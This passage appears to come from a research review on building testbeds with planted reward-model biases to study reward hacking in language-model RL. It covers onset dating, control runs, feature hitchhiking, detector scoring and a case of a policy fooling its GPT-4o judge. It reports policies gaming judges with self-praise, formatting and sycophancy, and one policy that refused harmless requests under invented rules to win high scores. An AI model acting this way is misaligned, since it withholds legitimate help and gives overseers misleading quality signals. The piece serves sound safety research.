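The documents alone were not enough. For each prompt, the researchers sampled two answers normally and four under an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. For those four, they also wrote the first lines of the model's plan to exploit the reward model's biases. The normal answers exploited the biases less. The researchers paired the two answers that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest, and used Direct Preference Optimization instead of reinforcement learning to train the model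 to prefer the answers that exploited more.

The model also became more likely to exploit five biases that the researchers had left out of this preference training. That suited their purpose because it suggested that the model had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. In a testbed with a planted bias, however, a policy that has read about dozens of biases may start adding chocolate to recipes even if the judge in the current run gives no credit for it. An increase in a feature therefore no longer shows that the policy learned it from the reward.

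Training a model on a library of documents about the judge's weaknesses is also unusual. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that researchers can be more confident that findings from a deliberately flawed model will carry over to future models if that model's training resembles a plausible way for the flaw to arise. A small share of bad examples left in the fine-tuning data is a more plausible source of the flaw than such a library.

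## Keeping the bias separate from genuine quality

A feature that a policy finds easily can be a poor indicator of hacking. Suppose good medical answers often end with an offer of further help, and poor ones seldom do. A policy that is learning to answer well will make the offer more often, so it will soon earn any bonus the judge gives for it. But it would have made the offer more often without the bonus, so the increase is weak evidence of hacking. If a feature appears mainly in poor answers, its spread would be strong evidence of hacking, but training for quality discourages it, so the policy may never exploit it.

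### The odds ratio

Wang and colleagues use an odds ratio to measure how closely each CHERRL feature accompanies quality. They call an answer successful if its clean reward is above 0.5, and they count only answers from the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any run. In this invented example, 30 of 1,000 answers have the feature:

| | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful answers | 10 | 490 |
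| Unsuccessful answers | 20 | 480 |

odds ratio = (10/490) / (20/480) = 0.49

The odds that a successful answer has the feature are about half the odds for an unsuccessful one, which is an odds ratio of about 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio above 1 would mean it is more common in successful answers.

The ratio does not depend on how common the feature is overall, so a feature in 3% of answers can have the same ratio as one in 30%. For rare features it is also imprecise. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from 0.23 to 1.06. Wang and colleagues give no intervals for their own ratios, which are:

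| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, onset came later as the ratio fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality reinforces features that accompany good answers, so the policy produces them more often and encounters the bonus sooner.

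Their results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that biases entangled with the clean reward are easier to discover. The three features with the earliest onsets had ratios of 0.91, 1.02 and 1.09, so they had little connection with quality in either direction. If the pattern is real, the policy can find a feature early even if it doesn't accompany good answers, as long as it isn't typical of bad ones. The two criteria would then conflict less than they first appear to.

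### What six runs can show

Three runs would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and both datasets would do so one time in 36. That is suggestive, but both low ratios and both of the latest onsets come from self-praise, so anything else that slows self-praise would produce much the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi list CHERRL among the studies whose central results rest on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. If the theory is right, the two runs without hacking should also have low ratios, but Wang and colleagues don't publish them.

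The runs with different bonus sizes provide a further test:

| Bonus size (α) | Format: ratio | Format: onset | Lexical: ratio | Lexical: onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

In this table, the inverse relationship holds only at a bonus size of 0.5, although Wang and colleagues write that it holds at every size. At 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias has the higher ratio and the later onset. When they calculated the ratios from the first 30 steps instead of 60, the format bias had the higher ratio at all three sizes. The comparison is imperfect because the format runs used VerInstruct and the lexical runs used HealthBench. The lexical ratio alone also varied from 0.79 to 0.91 across the three runs, so small differences between ratios mean little.

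The size of the bonus is another reason for doubt. In the 1,000-answer example, suppose that successful answers have an average clean reward of 0.7 and the others 0.3. Answers with the feature then average 0.43 and answers without it 0.50. After subtracting this difference of 0.07, a bonus of 0.5 still gives the policy a net gain of 0.43 for using the feature. That is only about a seventh less than the full bonus, which hardly explains why self-praise took at least four times as long to emerge as the lexical bias on the same dataset.

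Rarity could be a simpler explanation. Lyu and colleagues found that the time to onset is almost inversely proportional to exposure, so hacking should take about five times as long to begin when a feature is a fifth as common. Wang and colleagues themselves blame rarity for the two runs without hacking. They don't report how often the policy produced any of the features at the start, so readers can't tell whether self-praise was rarer than the others.

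The best evidence that association matters in its own right comes from the keyword experiments of Egashira and colleagues. For each trigger, they calculated a conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage made training collapse, while common triggers with a positive one usually only made it level off too early. Frequency also affected the outcome. But the triggers all came from phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers, so the experiments don't cover features that a policy rarely writes.

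Conditional advantage is also a better measure than the odds ratio because it compares each answer with others to the same prompt, as GRPO does, while the odds ratio pools all prompts. If a policy tends to offer further help when a question is easy, and most answers to easy questions succeed, the offer will have a high odds ratio even if it makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. An experimenter can estimate frequency and conditional advantage from one sample of the untrained policy's answers, using the clean reward in place of a perfect checker.

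### How a feature spreads without a reward

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it also describes how a policy's habits change in training. For a feature of the text, it reduces to:

change in prevalence = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The derivation takes two steps. The new prevalence is the average of ω·s over the old answers, and the old prevalence is the average of s. Since ω must average 1, the difference between the two is the average of ω·s minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance. (The full equation has a second term, for traits that can change while the text stays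 the same, such as activity inside the model.)

Suppose a policy has four equally likely answers to a prompt, two good and two poor. One training step raises the probability of each good answer to 30% and lowers that of each poor one to 20%, so ω is 1.2 for the good answers and 0.8 for the poor ones. If both good answers contain the phrase "feel free" and neither poor one does, the prevalence of the phrase rises from 50% to 60%. If one good answer and one poor answer contain it, the prevalence stays at 50%.

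The reward doesn't appear in the equation, so a feature spreads whenever the answers that training makes more likely tend to have it, even if nobody rewarded the feature. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They simulated it with 512 prompts, 16 possible answers to each, and a reward that depended only on quality. The feature became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

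They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and came with a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, and trained another set of models without hints. To measure the influence of hints, they gave every trained model 512 questions with wrong hints. They compared how often a model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong option.

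| Training hints | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|
| Correct 50%, 75% or 90% of the time | The model followed almost every one |
| Correct 10% or 25% of the time | Near zero |
| None | Near zero |

When hints were right 25% of the time, following them was no better than guessing randomly among the four options. When they were right 50% of the time, following them doubled a guessing model's chance of a correct answer, so copying hints helped earn the reward rather than merely accompanying good answers.

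The simulation is the purer case of hitchhiking. The lesson for a planted flaw is the same, because a habit can come to dominate a policy within 100 training steps even when no part of the reward refers to it.

The equation can account for such changes only after they happen, because calculating ω requires the policy from after the step. In the hint experiment, its estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change on a scale from 0 to 1.

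### A control run on the clean reward

If a feature can spread without a bonus, its prevalence in the biased run doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. For that, the experimenter needs a second run with the same starting policy, prompts and settings but only the clean reward, and has to count the feature in both runs by the same rule. An invented example:

| Step | Prevalence with the bonus | Prevalence on the clean reward alone | Difference |
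|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| 100 | 9% | 8% | 1 point |
| 200 | 45% | 14% | 31 points |
| 300 | 80% | 17% | 63 points |

By step 100 of the biased run, the feature was more than four times as common as at the start, but the control shows that nearly all of that increase would have happened without the bonus. Someone who saw only the biased run might conclude that the policy had begun to exploit the bonus.

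The control can also reveal a larger effect than the change in raw counts. If training for quality would have cut self-praise from 4% of answers to 1%, a biased run in which it stays at 4% contains some exploitation.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often the policies they trained on the clean reward alone produced the four features, so their published results don't show whether policies exploited the bias or the features increased along with genuine quality. Counting the features in answers saved from those runs would supply the missing rates and take little work.

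The runs should differ as little as possible. In the hint experiment, Soubki and colleagues gave every condition the same questions and answer options in the same order within each seed. Several pairs of runs are better than one, because Deng and colleagues found that onset varied widely between identical runs.

Even with a well-matched control, we can't tell whether a feature spreads on the clean reward because it accompanies good answers or because the clean judge favours the feature itself.

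### When the clean judge is wrong

If the clean judge favours the target feature, hacking looks like improvement. A policy can also learn to fool the clean judge in ways unrelated to that feature.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the gold-standard judge score the results.

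Policies trained against judges that didn't reason showed ordinary reward hacking. Their training scores approached the maximum of 9 while their gold-standard scores fell. For policies trained against reasoning judges, both scores rose, and the gold-standard score climbed fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps. These curves look like those of a policy that has learned to give excellent answers.

The researchers read the answers and found that one of these policies was refusing harmless requests, citing invented rules against them, and then praising its own refusals. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. Changing the gold-standard judge's prompt to target the trick didn't solve the problem. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's answers above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the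 time.

The gold-standard judge was vulnerable in this way only when the smaller judges had been trained on its written reasoning. Policies trained against reasoning judges without that training scored well with their own judge but poorly with the gold standard. A reference judge therefore seems more vulnerable when it resembles the judge that supplies the reward.

In CHERRL the risk is greater still. The clean reward is part of the training reward, so the policy gains directly from any answer that fools the clean judge, with or without the planted feature. A rising clean reward in either the biased run or the control could reflect such hacking. Gupta and Joshi list protecting the reference judge from hacking as an open problem.

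The hand check of CHERRL's clean judge, in which two authors' scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, covered 24 training steps from different runs. The small difference is reassuring about the judge's general accuracy, but it leaves several possibilities open:

- The judge could favour the target feature. An average of absolute differences has no direction. If half the answers had the feature and the judge overrated each of those by 0.19 while scoring the rest perfectly, the average difference would still be 0.095.
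- The judge could become less accurate as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues give one figure for all 24 steps, with no comparison between early and late training.
- The rubrics could be at fault. The authors used the same ones, so they would have repeated any mistake in them.

A more useful check would report the judge's average signed error separately for answers with and without the feature, and for early and late steps. It would also have some of the human raters work without the rubric. It is worth reading at least a few dozen late answers, which is enough to notice if a policy has stopped answering questions.

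### Inserting the feature into fixed answers

Experimenters can test whether the clean judge favours the feature itself by adding it to answers and changing nothing else. Malte Andersson used the same approach in a study of widowbirds that Soubki and colleagues describe. He cut feathers from some males' long tails and glued them onto other males' tails. The males with lengthened tails had more success in mating but were no better at holding their territories, so the females were responding to the tail itself.

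For a judge, the test needs a few hundred answers from the untrained policy, both good and poor. The clean judge scores each answer as it stands, with the target feature added, and with a neutral sentence of the same length added. The neutral sentence shows whether the judge is reacting to length. Suppose the average scores for 400 answers are:

| Version | Average clean score |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.52 |
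| With a neutral sentence | 0.54 |
| With a sentence of self-praise | 0.55 |

If the judge is as noisy as in the earlier rescoring example, each difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.007. The increase of 0.03 from adding self-praise is therefore real, but most of it seems to come from length. The remaining 0.01 could be chance and is tiny compared with a bonus of 0.5.

A large increase in the judge's score would rule the feature out as a target. The judge might already be biased toward the feature, or the feature might make the answers better. For example, a sentence on when to call an ambulance improves many medical answers, and human raters would probably agree with a judge that rewarded it. Either way, the judge would reward the policy for adding the feature even without the planted bonus.

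The insertion test complements conditional advantage. If answers with the feature tend to score well but adding it doesn't change the score, the feature merely accompanies quality. It may still spread along with quality, and the control run will show how much.

A sentence that experimenters insert may fit the answer less well than one the policy writes itself. Late in training, experimenters can check for this by deleting the feature from answers that contain it and scoring them again.

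### Other features that change with the target

When a bonus makes answers with the target feature more likely, Price's equation implies that any other feature that tends to appear alongside it will spread too. If answers that praise themselves also tend to be long and confident, a bonus for self-praise may produce longer and more confident answers. A fall in quality could then come from overconfidence instead of self-praise.

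In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how such side effects can arise when developers try to remove a bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a learned reward model, subtracting a length penalty from the reward. They ran four seeds for each of two penalty sizes and for a control with no penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
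| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty worked as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less factually accurate. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. In the control runs, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because reducing the reward for one feature shifts training pressure onto another.

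They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't detect the problem, even if researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set. They construct four starting policies for which all such scores are identical. Removing the bias succeeds cleanly with one policy, improves quality but shifts the pressure onto a different feature with another, and fails with the other two. The outcome depends on what the policy writes after training, and the fixed set doesn't contain those answers. The insertion test has the same limitation because it also uses fixed answers.

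Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's own answers. Some links between features are hard to guess. For example, eight models gave 14,375 answers to people who had described a conflict in which other readers judged them at fault. After adjusting for model and prompt, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A planted bonus for brevity might therefore also increase sycophancy.

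In a CHERRL-style experiment, researchers should track these features in both the control run and the biased run. They should also track them when testing a remedy, because a penalty may eliminate self-praise without stopping the hacking if the policy starts earning undeserved marks by sounding certain instead.

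## Measuring exploitation and dating its start

When a policy exploits a planted bias, it matters both when it starts using the target feature and when its answers start to get worse. The decline in answers may come much later, or never. CHERRL's procedure tries to find the step at which the policy starts using the feature.

### How CHERRL dates the onset

Wang and colleagues calculate two signals at every training step:

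- Reward gap: the average difference between the proxy and clean rewards, which equals the bonus size times the share of answers that earned the bonus.
- High-score share: among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, the percentage that show the feature. A text-matching rule decides which answers show it, not the judge that awards the bonus. If fewer than 20 answers score that high, the step gets no value.

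They smooth both signals by averaging each step with the two before and the two after. A candidate onset is the first step at which both smoothed signals reach their thresholds. Because any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they try three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the high-score share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 candidates. They take the most frequent candidate as the onset, choosing the earlier step if there is a tie. The earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it.

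| Run | Onset | Interval | Width (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| HealthBench self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| HealthBench tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| VerInstruct self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| VerInstruct lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

In every run, the onset is at the start of its interval or one step later. The tie-break may explain this. If the high-score share has already passed 30% when the gap reaches 0.08, all four pairs with that gap threshold give the same step. The four pairs with a threshold of 0.10 then all give one later step, and the four with 0.12 give another. The three steps tie, and the rule picks the earliest. The onset is therefore best read as the start of a transition, and the 12 pairs may contain only three different dates.

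### Sharp and gradual onsets

For the HealthBench lexical bias, which rewarded closing lines like "feel free", the estimated start of exploitation falls within an interval of only 4 steps. The feature spread so fast that every pair of thresholds gave nearly the same date. The format bias on VerInstruct spread slowly, so its date depends mainly on the thresholds.

A sharp onset is better for any experiment that needs a start date for hacking, such as scoring a detector or comparing the policy just before and just after that date. But it leaves little time to observe the transition. The lexical feature went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps, so researchers who saved the policy every 20 steps could miss the whole rise.

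A gradual onset is better for testing early warning, because the feature's prevalence stays low or moderate for a long time. An experimenter can measure how common the feature must be before a monitor detects it, or test whether a remedy still works once a quarter of answers show it. Results from such a flaw are more informative when reported by prevalence than by step number.

The interval covers only the choice of thresholds within one run, so a repeat run could give a different date even if the interval is narrow. Deng and colleagues found an average error of about 24% between sets of identical runs. At step 91, that would be about 22 steps, more than five times the width of the interval.

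### Choosing a threshold

One reason to set the threshold at half of all answers, as Deng and colleagues do, is that a yes-or-no bonus varies most within a group when half the answers earn it. But a fixed threshold can fail for features that start out very common or very rare.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that offers hosted AI training, has examples of both. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using one particular word. The researchers recorded when half of the stories contained it:

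| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Whisper" gets an onset at step 0, before the policy has learned anything from the reward. "Tuesday" gets no onset, although it had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100, when the run ended.

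A rule based on the rise from the starting level avoids both problems. Lyu and colleagues required a rise of 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. When they varied the required rise from 2.5 to 10 points and tried accepting a single evaluation, they counted 9 to 12 events in their core runs. Their main conclusion, that exposure predicts exploitation better than the false-positive rate alone, held throughout.

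CHERRL's thresholds are also fixed levels, which matters for the lexical bias on VerInstruct because some answers already contained the rewarded words before the policy exploited them. Subtracting the words' prevalence in a control run would correct for this.

### How the high-score group exaggerates prevalence

If the feature earns a bonus of 0.5, an answer with it needs a clean reward of only 0.49 to enter the high-scoring group, while any other answer needs 0.99. Answers with the feature are therefore overrepresented in that group.

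Suppose 10% of all answers show the feature, 60% have a clean reward of at least 0.49, and 10% have a clean reward of at least 0.99. Suppose also that the feature is unrelated to quality and that nothing caps or rescales the total score.

| | Share of all answers | Chance of entering the group | Share of all answers that enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Without the feature | 90% | 10% | 9% |

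High-scoring answers make up 15% of all answers, and high-scoring answers with the feature make up 6%. The feature therefore appears in 40% of high-scoring answers, which is four times its real prevalence and above even the strictest threshold. In this example, the thresholds of 15% to 30% would be reached at a real prevalence of only 2.9% to 6.7%.

This wouldn't count as an onset yet under the rule, because the gap is 0.05 and the lowest threshold is 0.08. The gap reaches 0.08 when 16% of answers have the feature, and by then 53% of the group has it. The second condition doesn't affect the date, which is how the three-way tie described above arises.

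The group can also be too small. If quality falls so far that hardly any answer has a clean reward of 0.49, fewer than 20 answers may reach 0.99 even if every answer has the feature. The rule would then give no onset for a very harmful case of hacking.

Wang and colleagues count the feature only in high-scoring answers because they want to know whether it appears in the answers that training rewards most. That is reasonable, but it doesn't measure the feature's overall prevalence. Experimenters should also count the feature in all answers and use that figure to date the start of exploitation.

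### When quality begins to fall

Neither of CHERRL's signals uses the level of the clean reward, so the rule would assign an onset even to a policy that improved at the task while adopting the feature. The rule checks only half of the definition of hacking that Wang and colleagues use, in which the bias term rises while true quality stalls or falls. Their plots show the clean reward flattening or falling in all six runs, but the rule doesn't date that change.

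Other studies measure directly when the harm begins. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge graded the policy every 20 steps on medical questions from outside the training set. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues with a weak judge, performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. The training judge's scores were highest at or near the end of that run, so they did not reveal the decline.

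Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should converge as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. With weak judges, they stopped converging partway through training. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. That is precise enough to decide roughly when to stop training, but far too coarse to check a date like CHERRL's.

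A peak also doesn't measure all the harm, because the policy might have kept improving under a better reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this lost improvement exactly in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a small model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could run the program on all 124,416 possible requests, so they could compute which details had determined the decision and give every explanation a true score.

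One of Arunkumar and colleagues' flawed checkers rewarded an explanation if the details it cited were enough to determine the decision. It didn't penalize irrelevant details, so the policy learned to add them. One explanation from late in training cited eight details when only three mattered. The true score fell by 0.06, from 0.731 to 0.667. But policies trained with the exact score rose to 0.871 on average, about 0.20 higher than the policy trained with the flawed checker. Arunkumar and colleagues call this 0.20 gap the damage.

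A loss of quality alone doesn't prove hacking either. Another checker accepted any explanation that named the right decision. Almost every answer earned full marks immediately, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps. Its true score ended at 0.714, well below the control, although it had not exploited anything. Evidence of hacking therefore requires both a rise in the planted feature and a loss of quality relative to the control.

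In CHERRL, researchers could date the start of the harm to when the clean reward in the biased run falls more than a set margin below that in the control run. This would work only if the clean judge doesn't also favour the feature.

### Validating the feature detector

Every start date for exploitation depends on a rule for recognizing the feature, and the rule has to specify which borderline cases count. Under CHERRL's format rule, answers with exactly three section headers count, but plain lists of three items don't, because they are common in ordinary answers.

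The rule must also specify whether a correct answer can count as a hack. Lyu and colleagues count a trick as a hack only if the answer is wrong and the judge accepts it. Deng and colleagues count even a correct program as a hack if the policy also wrote a test function that would pass worthless code. The first definition measures undeserved rewards, and the second also captures attempts to cheat. The two definitions could give different onsets for the same run.

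To check whether people can recognize CHERRL's features reliably, five of the paper's authors labelled 120 answers from four of the six runs. From each run, they took 10 answers from before the onset, 10 from around it and 10 from after it. They could not see which period an answer came from, what reward it had received or how the others had labelled it. Each author marked the feature as absent, weak or dominant.

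The authors agreed closely. All five gave the same label to 85 of the 120 answers, and at least three agreed on every answer. On 34 of the other 35, they differed only between neighbouring labels, such as absent and weak. Krippendorff's α (unrelated to the bonus size) was 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

This shows that the features are clear enough for people to recognize, which is an advantage in a planted flaw. It doesn't show that the matching rule detects them, because the paper doesn't compare the rule's results with the authors' labels. The paper also doesn't report how the labels differed between the three periods, so the audit doesn't test the onset dates. Wang and colleagues could make both comparisons with their existing labels. The audit also left out the two runs with the earliest onsets, HealthBench tone and HealthBench lexical.

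Lyu and colleagues tested their detectors for mathematical tricks more directly:

- Known tricks: the detectors matched all 6,123 labels in a published collection, after the researchers replaced its "gibberish" entries with genuinely random text.
- Ordinary solutions: they flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. The rate of false alarms on text like this is therefore probably below 0.03%.
- Variants: they classified 40 hand-written variations correctly.
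- The policy's own answers: they agreed with human labels on all 150 answers that two annotators had labelled without seeing the detectors' verdicts.

The last test is the most relevant, because published solutions are tidier than what a small model writes midway through training. With 150 answers, an error rate of up to 2% could still go unnoticed. The sample was chosen to include wrong answers that the judge had accepted but that matched no known trick, because a new exploit would appear among them.

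The detectors are strict and treat any answer with at least three digits or two mathematical expressions as an ordinary attempt, even if it also claims to be correct. This keeps false alarms low, but the detectors would miss a policy that learned to add a little arithmetic to its claim.

If the bias favors an exact word, as in Prime Intellect's experiments, a text search detects that word without error but can miss other changes. When the policy was rewarded for "Tuesday", nine other words the researchers tracked changed in frequency by more than 5 percentage points, apparently because the policy had begun to tell a different kind of story.

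### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a run in which hacking should occur. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the training or the detector. Lyu and colleagues ran positive controls with two judges. They had built the first to accept any unboxed answer, and the policy exploited it. Policies had exploited the second, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, in earlier research, and policies seeded with tricks exploited it in all three runs on hard problems.

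A negative control is a run in which hacking should not occur. One set of controls used xVerify-0.5B-I, a judge that accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems. Another used policies that had never seen examples of the tricks. Neither set had any events. Without such runs, an experimenter can't tell how often ordinary drift in the policy's style would trigger the onset rule.

In CHERRL, the policies trained on the clean reward alone can serve as a negative control, but the onset rule can't be applied to them directly. They receive no bonus, so the gap between the two rewards is always zero and the rule can never detect an onset. To fix this, the detecting judge can also read the control answers and log the bonus they would have received, without adding it to the training reward. The same rule can then run on both sets of logs. If it detects an onset in the control, the thresholds are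 too low or the feature is spreading for a reason other than the bonus.

A positive control would help explain the two CHERRL runs that showed no hacking. Experimenters could fine-tune the policy on a few examples of the missing feature and repeat the run. If the policy then exploited the bonus, the feature's rarity would probably explain why it hadn't before. If the feature became common in the answers but the gap stayed flat, experimenters would suspect the detecting judge.

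### Evidence of harm from outside the reward

Benchmarks not used in training are the best check on whether a hacked policy has become worse. The table compares each hacked CHERRL policy with the policy trained on the same dataset without a bias. The main test was IFBench for the VerInstruct policies and HealthBench for the others.

| Hacked policy | Main test | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
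| VerInstruct lexical | −6.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| VerInstruct self-praise | −9.6 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| VerInstruct format | −6.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| HealthBench lexical | −3.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| HealthBench tone | −4.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| HealthBench self-praise | −11.3 | −2.1 | −0.8 |

All six policies did worse on the main test. The IFBench result is the stronger evidence, because programs can check whether a response follows its instructions, while HealthBench uses rubrics much like those in training. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

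Self-praise did the most damage on both datasets even though its runs had the latest onsets, so an early onset does not indicate greater harm.

Results are mixed on Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares pairs of answers. Three scores are about the same as the control or slightly higher, two are clearly lower, and the VerInstruct self-praise policy gained 2 points while losing almost 10 on IFBench. If the comparing model favors answers containing self-praise, as Wang and colleagues' explanation implies, deleting the self-praise and repeating the comparison should remove the gain. The control is needed here too, because training on VerInstruct without any bias lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.3 to 8.5.

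### Scoring automatic detectors

Once researchers have dated the start of hacking, they can measure how accurately an automatic detector finds it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs containing the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean reward or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and narrows down when the exploitation began.

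They scored each detector by how far its date fell from the onset and from the interval, counting any date inside the interval as zero error. Over the six runs, the best version of the agent was off by a total of 120 steps from the onsets but only 11 from the intervals. In the format run, it chose step 383, which was 82 steps from the onset but well inside the wide interval. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had total interval errors of 80 to 329 steps depending on the model behind it. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps found no hacking in three of the six runs.

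The format run also shows why gradual flaws are poor for ranking detectors. Five of the eight detectors got a perfect interval score on that run, though their dates ranged from step 331 to step 437. Only one detector got a perfect score on the HealthBench lexical run, which has a 4-step interval.

A detector can also date the start of hacking correctly but misidentify the bias being exploited. One version of the agent dated the start in the HealthBench self-praise run to within a step but reported that the policy was exploiting a format template. Because the experimenters know which bias they planted, they could score the diagnosis as well as the date. They could also test for false alarms on the two runs without hacking and on the policies trained on the clean reward. These results don't measure false alarms because all six runs behind them contained hacking.

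## Using a bias the judge already has

Experimenters can also use an unmodified judge and rely on a bias it already has. The judge then returns one score, with no separate record of the points the bias added. Experimenters have to find a bias, estimate how many points it is worth, and measure answer quality with something other than that judge.

Candidate biases are fairly easy to find. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched a judge's own likely outputs for text that would get its approval. The most effective text got wrong answers accepted more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic text did much worse, reaching at most 23% on judges built on Qwen or Gemma models. The lower figure is more useful because a policy is more likely to produce realistic text.

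Experimenters can estimate the size of an existing bias by inserting the feature it favors into fixed answers and rescoring them, as they would for a clean judge. They can't strengthen the bias if it proves too small. They also need an answer key, human raters or a panel of other judges to measure answer quality, and without one of these they may not notice the hacking.

### The SimpleQA case

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a hack that appeared by accident. Su trained each of four models on each of four task mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. Twelve runs included questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 1 or 0, using a long grading template that OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Su used SimpleQA's own questions only for testing,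 and GPT-4o graded those answers too.

In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained on HotpotQA alone and scored about 5% on SimpleQA for roughly 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, its SimpleQA score rose to about 95% and its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

Su first checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. At the end of training, on a fixed sample of 150 questions, GPT-4o accepted 47 answers (31.3%), but only about 15% of those contained the reference, and 40 lacked it. Su's summary gives the share of "correct" answers that contained the reference as 6.7%, but the detailed results show that 6.7% is the share of all 150 answers. Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% acceptance rate is so far below the 95% in the training plot.

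Next, Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. The total varied by about 1 percentage point, and at least 95% of answers got the same grade every time, so the errors were systematic.

The answers had changed in appearance. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had section headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. They were also longer and had more bold text and bullet points.

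To test whether layout alone raised the scores, Su asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to each add structure to the answers without changing their content. The original judge then graded the new versions.

| Answers | Test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Hacked model | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained model | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
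| Hacked model | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The untrained model gained 7 to 15 points, which suggests that the judge favoured structured answers before any training. The hacked model lost points in three of the four comparisons. Su concludes that it had already learned a layout that suited the judge, so any change lowered its score. The 10-point gain on SimpleQA doesn't fit that explanation. The gains may also have come from GPT-4o and GPT-5 correcting some answers while reformatting them. Counting reference answers before and after reformatting would settle this, but Su doesn't report the count.

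Su then replaced the long template with a five-line prompt for judging whether the answer means the same as the reference. Su also lowered the judge's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, from 0.5 to 0. Su has since trained many more models and seen no more reward hacking.

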